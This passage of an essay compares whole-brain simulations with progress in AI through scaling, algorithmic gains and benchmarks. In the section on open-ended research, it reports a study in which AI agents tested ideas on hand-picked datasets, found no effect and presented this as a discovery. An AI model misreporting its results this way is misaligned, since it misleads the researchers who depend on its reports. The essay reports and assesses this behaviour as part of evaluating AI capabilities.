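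The method can miss patterns in real wiring. An electron-microscope map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex showed that one class of inhibitory neuron mostly contacts the area around other cells' bodies, while another preferentially contacts inhibitory neurons. The method cannot reproduce this selectivity because it starts from wherever branches happen to pass and deletes contacts without regard to cell type. When the team rewired the model to include these patterns, its inhibitory neurons received more inhibition and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates. Markram had hoped that rules would make a complete map unnecessary, but researchers needed a map to discover what this rule left out.

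### The billion-euro project

Markram's European project, the Human Brain Project, began before either of these models appeared. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reports that on 23 January 2013 the European Commission chose the project as one of two winners of grants worth about a billion euros each, and describes many neuroscientists as "in an uproar" over the idea. The ten-year plan involved scores of institutions, and its best-known goal was to simulate the human brain.

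The dispute escalated in 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a group studying cognition from the core of their plan for the next phase. In July more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, and hundreds more later signed it. They argued that the project took too narrow an approach and was at serious risk of missing its goals, and that its management lacked openness and independent oversight. They asked for an outside review and threatened to boycott the project's funding calls if the Commission did not act.

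Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany, led a mediation. Its March 2015 report accepted much of the criticism and recommended a new management system, the return of research on cognition, and a focus on tools that other scientists could use. The board dissolved the three-man executive committee through which Markram had run the project. From then on, simulating a whole human brain was no longer the project's organising aim.

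The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 and cost about 600 million euros. It left behind EBRAINS, an online service that gives researchers access to brain data, models and computing. Its members also produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and developed two large neuromorphic machines, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. Some members built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons decide where to operate, and the models entered a clinical trial.

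Participants tend to judge the project by these tools and by the collaboration it created between neuroscientists and computer scientists, while critics judge it by its original promise. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who worked on the project and had publicly criticised it since 2014, complained when it ended that its results were fragmented.

Both judgements are reasonable, but neither is much evidence of whether Markram's method could work. After 2015 most of the money went to other things, so nobody learned what spending a billion euros on building a brain up from its details would achieve. The quarrel itself, however, counts against the claim that science already has the principles, because hundreds of the scientists who would have to supply them objected that the plan was premature or too narrow.

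Blue Brain is a better test, because it continued with Swiss funding until the end of 2024 and kept to Markram's approach. Its largest model has one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain. The model doesn't meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation either, since it covers only part of a brain and its wiring is inferred.

### A mouse cortex that had the right spikes for the wrong reasons

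The Allen Institute took a similar approach to the part of the mouse cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues published a model with about 230,000 neurons. They built two versions with identical wiring. One had about 50,000 biophysical neurons at its centre, surrounded by point neurons, and the other had only point neurons. Both produced similar firing rates when shown moving patterns, so modelling the branches and ion channels added little for this purpose.

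Billeh's team adjusted the strengths of the connections until the firing rates resembled those of real mice. Blue Brain's modellers avoid such adjustments because they think a synapse's strength should stay the same in the full network if it is right in a test of two cells. Isbister and colleagues credit the Allen model with a more realistic treatment of outside input, which arrives through synapses on the dendrites instead of as current in the cell body.

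In 2023 Atle Rimehaug and colleagues compared the detailed version with a different kind of measurement. Electrodes in the cortex pick up spikes and also slower voltage changes, which researchers can use to calculate where current enters and leaves the cells in each layer. The model's firing rates were roughly right, but its pattern of currents was not.

The team repaired the model by changing the strengths of some synapses, moving others to different positions on the dendrites, and adding input from higher visual areas. They found that the errors in firing rates and in currents were largely independent, since changing synaptic strengths mainly affected the firing rates and moving synapses mainly affected the currents.

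A modeller who checks only spikes could therefore put thousands of synapses in the wrong place and never notice. This supports Markram's case for detail, because a point neuron has no dendrites and so cannot reveal such a mistake. It also means that any claim that a model "reproduces" brain activity depends heavily on what the modellers measured.

### Spaun and the case for starting from function

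The Canadian theorist Chris Eliasmith took the opposite approach. In 2012 he and his colleagues published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million point neurons. They began with a theory of what the main parts of the brain do, such as recognising images, holding items in memory and choosing the next action. They then calculated the connections that would make groups of neurons do those jobs.

A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose two neurons represent a number x between −1 and 1. The first fires 50(1 + x) times a second and the second 50(1 − x) times. Multiplying the first rate by 0.01 and the second by −0.01, then adding the results, recovers the number:

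0.01 × 50(1 + x) − 0.01 × 50(1 − x) = x

Doubling both multipliers sends on 2x instead. With many neurons that respond differently, a computer can find multipliers that approximate more complicated functions, such as x². The multipliers and the sensitivity of each receiving neuron together give the strength of every synapse, so modelers don't have to measure those strengths.

Spaun sees small images, mostly of digits, and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. It can perform eight tasks:

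- copy a handwritten digit in its own style;
- recognise digits;
- learn by trial and error which of several choices pays best;
- repeat a list from memory;
- count;
- answer simple questions about a list;
- work out a rule from examples and apply it;
- complete patterns like those in some intelligence tests.

The same network does all of these, and a symbol at the start determines which one it does. Like people, Spaun remembers the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle.

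| Model | Neurons | Where the wiring comes from | Tasks it can perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000, biophysical | Rules applied to a sample of cells | None |
| Blue Brain, 2026 | 4.2 million, biophysical | The same approach, plus data on longer connections | None |
| Allen Institute, 2020 | 230,000, biophysical and point neurons | Measured connection rates and fitted strengths | None |
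| Spaun, 2012 | 2.5 million, point neurons | Calculated from a theory of function | Eight |

The comparison in the last column is not quite fair, so it doesn't show that design beats detail. The cortical models cover pieces of tissue with no eyes, no limbs and little of the rest of the brain. A slice of real rat cortex in a dish can't count or recognise digits either. We would not expect a model of such tissue to do these tasks even if every synapse were correct, so the comparison doesn't refute Markram.

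Spaun shows that simple neurons are enough for a range of small cognitive tasks, provided that someone knows how to connect them. Eliasmith's team had to work out how each task could be done before Spaun could do it, and Spaun can't learn a new kind of task beyond its original eight by itself. Giving it a thousand times as many neurons would not change this. Its builders avoided the structure-to-function problem, but they needed a theory of every ability they wanted, and nobody has such a theory for most of what people do.

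Markram's strongest objection to models like Spaun is that they can't explain what all the biological detail is for, or what happens when a disease or drug alters it. In 2016 Eliasmith and two colleagues tested how far the two approaches could be combined by replacing some of Spaun's point neurons with biophysical ones. The new version did about as well as the old one at recognising digits, remembering lists and counting. But the researchers could now also simulate a poison that blocks sodium channels and see how this molecular change affected performance on these tasks.

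## Human-sized simulations and the problem of parallel computing

Spaun and Blue Brain's largest model have only a few million neurons each. Running a human-sized model, with 86 billion, is hard partly because brains and computers divide up their work differently. A neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond to its inputs, about a million times as long as a computer chip needs for one step. But a brain's neurons all work at the same time, and some people suspect that this parallelism is what computers lack.

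### The hundred-step argument

In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard pointed out that cognitive scientists almost always modelled the mind on serial computers, which do one thing after another. They thought timing showed that this was a mistake:

1. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to respond.
2. A person can recognise a face or a word in about half a second.
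3. So a chain of neurons, each waiting for the one before, can be only about 100 steps long.
4. AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks, so the brain can't be running a program of that kind.

A later article, *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, adds that a neuron can send only a few bits to the next one in the time available, too few to convey a complicated structure such as the meaning of a sentence. The knowledge must therefore lie in the connections between neurons, which is why researchers call such models "connectionist".

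This was a strong objection to rule-following programs as models of human thought. It leaves open whether a serial computer could do what the brain does, because it limits the number of sequential steps but not the amount of work done in each.

A serial computer can imitate a parallel network exactly. The program keeps one list of the neurons' current states and another of their next states. It updates the neurons one at a time, reading from the first list and writing to the second, and then swaps the lists. The result is the same as if all the neurons had changed at once.

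By Carlsmith's central estimate, half a second of brain activity is equivalent to about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. A single processor core that does ten billion operations a second would need about 14 hours to perform them.

Supercomputers are also parallel, with millions of cores, but they work best when each core can handle its part of the problem independently. In Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?*, the physicist Luis Bettencourt says that they are poorly suited to simulating densely connected networks such as the brain, because each part has to communicate with many others. He adds that enough processing power can overcome this, though it takes more energy. Parallelism therefore gives brains a practical advantage, but computers can reproduce it.

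### When speed matters

Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, so a slow system can still count as intelligent. If a machine took a year to prove a theorem that a mathematician could prove in a week, it would still have proved it. But driving, conversation and most jobs require timely responses. A system that ran a hundred times too slowly couldn't roughly match people at them unless its environment slowed down too.

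Markram told Live Science in *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* that a finished brain model would still need to be taught to sense, act and make decisions. He planned to teach it in a virtual world, which can be slowed to match the model's speed. He said it would learn "in slow motion" even on an exascale computer, which does a billion billion calculations a second. One human-sized simulation has run 65 times slower than real time, and at that speed a 20-year upbringing would take 1,300 years.

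Slow simulations also hold back the research. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, note that some learning processes take hours or days in a living brain, so modellers would like to run simulations a hundred times faster than real time. Modellers also have to try many settings before a model fits the data, and the review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls large spiking models poorly suited to this. At 65 times slower than real time, even a thousand ten-second trials, which isn't many for a model with hundreds of unknown settings, would occupy an entire supercomputer for over a week.

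### From a "cat" to a human cerebellum

Serious competition to build larger simulations began at IBM. *The Cat Is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) described a network with 1.6 billion point neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. The simulation ran hundreds of times slower than real time and filled the computer's 144 terabytes of memory, about 16 bytes per synapse. The wiring followed measurements of how types of neuron connect in real cortex, but it was not a map of any particular brain.

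The "cat-scale" label infuriated Markram, whose own project ran on IBM computers. In an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer, he called the announcement a publicity stunt. He said the simulated neurons were points with no branches or realistic ion channels, and that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points.

Markram was right that the network had little in common with a cat's brain except size. His complaint about point neurons looks weaker now, since Shiu and colleagues used equally simple ones to predict what flies would do. The bigger difference is that the fly model had a fly's wiring and passed tests against living flies, while IBM's network didn't have a cat's wiring and wasn't tested on anything a cat can do.

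In 2012, the same IBM group simulated 530 billion very simple neurons, more than a human brain has, and over 100 trillion synapses. The simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than real time, and the group said it was not a realistic model of a human brain.

In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons connected by 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. The computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. According to Dice Insights' *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013), the team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test the computer and did not expect to discover anything about the brain. Its leader, Markus Diesmann, predicted that exascale computers would be able to simulate every neuron and synapse in a human brain, and hoped to have them within a decade. RIKEN (2013), the institute that ran the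 K computer, called the result encouraging news for the Human Brain Project.

Memory was a serious obstacle. R&D World reports that simulating about 1% of the brain's neurons, with all their connections, took the entire main memory of the largest supercomputers of the time.

In 2020 Hiroshi Yamaura, Jun Igarashi and Tadashi Yamazaki used the K computer to run a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, 578 times slower than real time. Most of these neurons are granule cells, which have very few inputs, so the model was easier to run than its neuron count suggests. The cerebellum also has a regular, layered structure, so the team could connect the cells by fairly simple rules. Unusually for a simulation of this size, the team also tested the model on a task. They gave it signals like those in a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, and its cells fired in patterns similar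 to those recorded in animals.

### A whole human brain and a detailed mouse cortex

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai then simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. Its Digital Brain, first called the Digital Twin Brain, has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

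The Fudan team used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small region should have and how strongly the regions connect, but the scans can't show individual synapses. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses.

The team adjusted the model until its activity resembled fMRI recordings, which track the flow of oxygen-rich blood. This is a weak test because each point in a recording averages over a huge number of neurons and several seconds, so very different patterns of spikes could produce the same signal. Even the Allen Institute's mouse model, which had roughly the right firing rates, had the wrong currents, and fMRI shows far less than electrodes do.

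In 2025 a Japanese and American team prioritized detail over size, simulating a mouse cortex with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation ran roughly 30 times slower than real time. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that the model covers 86 connected regions and uses Allen Institute databases of cell types and connections. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* suggests using the model to study how seizures spread and how brain waves affect attention.

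That run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, so each node simulated about 62 neurons. At the same rate, 86 billion neurons would need 1.4 billion nodes, or more than 9,000 machines of that size. If thinking depends on the branches and ion channels of individual neurons, and no shortcut can replace them, human-sized simulation is still a very long way off.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Source of the wiring |
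|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Hundreds | Connection rates measured in cortex |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 | Random |
| Cerebellum on K, 2020 | 68 billion | – | 578 | Rules based on anatomy |
| Digital Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | Brain scans, then chance |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million, biophysical | 26 billion | About 30 | Databases of mouse cells and connections |
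| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated | Brain scans, then chance |

### CerebroSim

CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues described in September 2026, roughly fulfils Diesmann's prediction of 2013. It has 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and it ran on 18,432 nodes of the exascale LineShine. The team built the network as follows:

1. Divide a brain scan into about 20,000 small blocks, 18,432 of them in the cortex.
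2. Give each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A block of cortex gets about 870,000 on average, and a block elsewhere about 46 million.
3. Use a second kind of scan, which follows water along nerve fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one block are to connect to each other block.
4. Draw the individual connections at random within those limits, and draw their strengths and delays at random too.
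5. Give the neurons random background input and let the network run.

About 20,000 blocks form at most 400 million pairs, so the scans provide at most one measured number for every 250,000 synapses. The remaining details of the wiring have to be set at random.

CerebroSim can save memory by not storing its synapses. When a neuron fires, the program recreates that neuron's connections with a random-number generator, using the same seed each time so that the connections don't change. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of what it had been.

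The trick depends on synapses that never change and can be generated from a short set of rules. A synapse whose strength reflected something the brain had learned would have to be stored in memory. The LineShine nodes used in the run have about 10 petabytes of memory in total, which is probably enough because a list of a real brain's synapses might take two, but nobody has such a list.

CerebroSim can't learn, because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence too limited to set learning rules for a whole brain. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't report how much brain time it simulated, so its speed relative to real time is unknown. It would be about 290 times slower than real time if the run covered ten seconds of brain activity, and about 50 times slower if it covered a minute.

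The paper's only biological results are the firing patterns of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, in normal and epileptic versions of the model. The epileptic network fires more irregularly and in clusters. Feng and colleagues describe this difference from plots, without comparing it with recordings from patients. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between spiking simulations and fMRI signals. The network receives no sights or sounds and has no task, so the run provides no evidence about intelligence.

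### Why 99% of the arithmetic goes unused

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' peak performance. The percentage was this low because simulating a spike mostly involves moving data and requires very little arithmetic.

When a spike arrives, the program looks up each synapse it affects and adds a number to the receiving neuron's input. One LineShine node can do 120.6 trillion operations a second, but its fastest memory supplies only about 8 trillion bytes a second. To use the node's full speed, a program must do about 15 operations for every byte it fetches.

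Suppose a synapse's target, strength and delay take up eight bytes, and using them takes one addition. The node then does an eighth of an operation per byte, which is less than 1% of its peak. This is a rough illustration, since the program does other work too. But actual performance at the synapses may be worse, because the receiving neurons are scattered through memory and the processor has to jump between them.

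Sending spikes between processors is just as awkward. The average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes, but network links typically approach full speed only with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Messages of CerebroSim's size would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. The work is also split among roughly 300,000 copies of the program, called processes, and each must send messages to about 19,000 others on average.

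Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going the same way. Because a spike takes time to travel along an axon, their program can also move the message during that delay while other work continues. These changes made the program 59% to 262% faster than with standard methods, depending on the test.

The processors also have to stay synchronized. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *OACM* that a simulator normally can't move a neuron forward in time until it has received every spike that might affect that neuron, so fast processors wait for slow ones. Their method lets processors run ahead and redo some of the work if a spike arrives late. In a model of a marmoset's brain, it was up to 1.4 times faster than the program they started from.

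Adding processors can even slow a simulation down. Schöfmann and colleagues ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on chips that keep memory beside each core. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips, a record for this model, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight.

This is why Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized simulations. By Sandberg and Bostrom's test, these are engineering problems. Better software and faster memory reliably reduce them, as progress since 2009 shows.

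### Hardware that imitates neurons

A synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch that value from somewhere else. Neuromorphic hardware imitates this by keeping memory close to the circuits that use it. Many designs also compute only when a spike arrives, which can save a lot of energy.

Manufacturers usually advertise such machines by their number of neurons. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China announced in 2025, has about 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and uses about 2,000 watts. Their power use is impressively low, but they allow only about 110 and 50 synapses per neuron, respectively.

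The model that Schöfmann and colleagues ran has 3,880 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, Hala Point has enough synapses for only 33 million neurons, fewer than a mouse brain has. This makes comparisons with animal brains misleading, though it isn't a failure on Intel's part, because Intel did not design the machine to model brains.

SpiNNaker, the machine in Manchester built for brain models, has about a million small cores. In 2019 Oliver Rhodes and colleagues ran the same patch of cortex on it in real time, using boards with 10,368 cores, or about one core for every seven neurons. If capacity scaled in proportion to the number of cores, the full machine could run some 7 million such neurons in real time, far fewer than the billion its designers had hoped for.

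Schöfmann and colleagues note that other designs, such as Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth chips, limit the connection strengths, delays and types of neuron that a modeller can use. BrainScaleS-2, which imitates neurons with analogue circuits, would need more than 2,000 chips to simulate the patch of cortex because each chip has only 131,072 synapses. The four chips that set the speed record were general-purpose AI processors, which suggests that nearby memory matters more than neuron-like circuits.

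Energy is the best argument for continuing with neuromorphic designs. The record run used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reached a synapse. At that efficiency, simulating 100 trillion synapses that each received one spike a second would take 1.3 million watts, compared with the brain's 20. A power station can supply that much, so for a single machine the extra power affects cost more than feasibility. Neuromorphic hardware could make a human-level program much cheaper to run, but researchers would still have to develop the program.

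### A brain-sized network without a brain's wiring

In the human-sized runs, existing machines held and updated as many simple neurons and synapses as a human brain has, which is evidence that the hardware is large enough. But the simulations ran slowly and without learning, and nobody knows whether neurons this simple are good enough, so the claim still isn't fully established.

The runs provide almost no evidence that size produces ability. Shiu and colleagues' shuffled fly model kept all its neurons but almost never responded to sugar. CerebroSim's connections are much more like the shuffled fly's than the real fly's. If CerebroSim can't think, that doesn't show that brain-sized networks can't, just as the shuffled model's failure doesn't show that real flies can't respond to sugar.

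Diesmann, now at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, expects more from larger simulations. His team plans to simulate a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, on Europe's JUPITER supercomputer. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that Diesmann thinks large networks can do kinds of things that small ones can't. He may be right about how neurons fire together. Modellers who shrink a network have to give each neuron fewer connections or fewer neurons to connect to, and either change can distort the network's activity. A full-sized simulation avoids that problem, but its activity won't necessarily amount to thinking.

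In the same article, the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny says that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". This seems right if the goal is to copy a brain. Schons writes that emulation would be impossible without a map of how the neurons connect, and no supercomputer can work out that map from a scan that blurs together hundreds of thousands of cells.

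A more promising defence of these networks is that they could start out random and learn. Artificial neural networks usually begin with random parameters and become useful through training. A brain-sized network might learn this way too if it had a suitable learning rule, something to learn from and enough speed to finish in a reasonable time. CerebroSim has no learning rule or senses, and adding neurons would not provide them.

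## AI systems built without copying a brain

Unlike CerebroSim, language models have a training procedure that turns a random network into one that predicts text well and solves problems correctly. Their builders borrow very little from neuroscience beyond the idea of a unit that adds up its inputs, so the models' results are the best evidence on whether engineers can design a mind without first understanding the brain.

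### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had ultimately beaten the alternatives by a wide margin. In chess, for instance, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of moves, which disappointed researchers who had spent years encoding what good players know. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling cost of computing. Building in human knowledge helps during a typical research project, but a few years later computers are much faster, and methods that can use the extra speed do better.

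Sutton's second lesson was that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thought researchers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover such things. If he is right, the designers of a mind don't need a theory of what it contains.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson* that the successes still took a great deal of human ingenuity, which had merely moved elsewhere. His main example is the networks that label photographs. Their designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and a network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. Other knowledge is missing, which leads to mistakes. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do that, because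 people know that stop signs are red. In Brooks's view, collecting enough labelled pictures to fix the problem would be another way of building in knowledge.

Later work partly supported both Brooks and Sutton. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained an image network without most of the structure that Brooks had described. It did worse than networks with that structure when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Enough data can evidently replace some of a designer's knowledge, as Sutton would expect. But people still had to invent the new kind of network and assemble 300 million labelled images.

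### What scaling laws predicted

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on the value of computing power. They trained many language models and measured the loss of each, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. If a model gives the actual next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. As long as neither the amount of text nor the size of the model was the limit, the average loss followed a simple rule:

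loss ∝ C^−0.05

Here C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right word a probability of 13.5% (e^−2). With ten times the compute, its loss would be 1.78 and the probability about 17%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2²⁰).

These gains look small, but the rule held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers could predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. By Sandberg and Bostrom's test, lowering the loss was an engineering problem, because a larger budget reliably lowered it. But the rule didn't predict what a model with a given loss could do, so nobody could have used it to work out when a model would start to solve equations or write working programs.

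It also assumes that training methods stay the same. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by training on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute.

### Separating computing power from method

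Improvements of this kind are called algorithmic progress, and nobody can observe them directly. Researchers infer them much as economists infer productivity growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional model as

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If capability rises twelvefold on some index while training compute rises fourfold, A must have tripled. Anything else that helped, such as better data, ends up in A as well.

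The resulting estimates differ widely. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of an eight-month halving time had a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. In December 2025 the AI researcher Aaron Scher suggested a much faster rate in a quick analysis posted online. He looked at how little compute later developers need to match earlier models, which is a somewhat different question because later developers can train on the outputs of better models.

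*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) investigated which inventions produced the progress. Ho's team had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For the 2025 paper, researchers removed known improvements from small models one by one, measured the effect, and added figures from other studies, but this explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing networks that read text one word at a time with transformers, which compare many words at once. The advantage of transformers grows with scale, and accounting for this raised the explained gain to almost 7,000-fold.

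| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | By a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Scher, 2025, for latecomers | By a factor of up to 60 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small models | By a factor of 1.5 at most |
| The same, allowing for scale | By a factor of about 2.2 |

A new method's advantage can grow with scale. Suppose, hypothetically, that loss falls with compute C as C^−0.04 for an old method and as C^−0.05 for a new one, and that the two are equally good at some small budget. At 10,000 times that budget, the old method needs ten times as much compute to match the new one. At 100 million times, it needs a hundred times as much.

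If real progress works like this, its rate depends on how large a computer one has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models ability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. It assumes that better algorithms shift the whole line upwards, which helps small and large training runs equally, but allows that they might make the line steeper instead. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, because a leading company may keep its best innovations to itself, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out.

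The dependence on scale partly supports Sutton. The transformer would have been less useful without large computers, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that a shortage of computing power would also make such inventions harder to discover. But researchers would have achieved much less with those computers if they hadn't had the transformer.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of ability rising without more training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which was six months older and clearly weaker. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning after the main training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Such models also write out long chains of reasoning before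 they answer, so part of the computing power has moved from training to use.

This favorable tradeoff may have been temporary. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget, which it expected in 2026 or 2027. A developer could multiply a tiny share by ten without adding much to total computing, but a share that is already half the budget can at most double.

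### Test scores up to November 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores come from different versions, because Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, but these changes are too small to explain the rise.

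ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to test whether a system can learn something new on the spot. The player gets a simple game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text and images it is working with).

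The same network scored 37 percentage points higher in one test than in the other because of how the software around it decided what it kept in view. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, which is sensible because every model then gets the same help. The higher score also counts when judging whether a machine can do the task, since the software is part of the machine. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

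The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff estimate how long a human expert would take over each task, then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human would take and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It was an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026.

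A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily be left alone for two working days. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the same model's horizon at 80% success at four hours. Both figures fit the formula with h = 16 and b = 1, which gives 99% success only for tasks of about ten minutes. The data don't justify extending the curve that far, but the ten-minute figure gives an idea of how unreliable models remain on long tasks.

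Long horizons are also poorly measured. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable because its tests had so few very long tasks. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) said that people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and that the other times were estimates.

### Work without an answer key

A program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem, but much human work has no set answer to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do such work. They obtained two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded its work.

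The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like the researchers' own. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers without hesitation, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had tried their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, found no effect, and presented this as a discovery. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. In dozens of rounds of review, the AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance. Many of the AI reviewers' comments matched what the human reviewers said later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

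Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is not very reliable in general. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted NeurIPS papers. Still, scores this low are hard to blame on bias, especially since AI reviewers found similar faults. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures.

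Newer models have improved at this sort of work but still do it badly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer, more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, including designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models' designs had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared there.

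*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' use of agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of those to write code for running models.

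Naam calculates that at 80% success, OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes, while forecasts based on benchmark scores imply tasks 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times tasks by how long they take a skilled programmer new to the problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about three times. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation might explain part of the rise in success rates.

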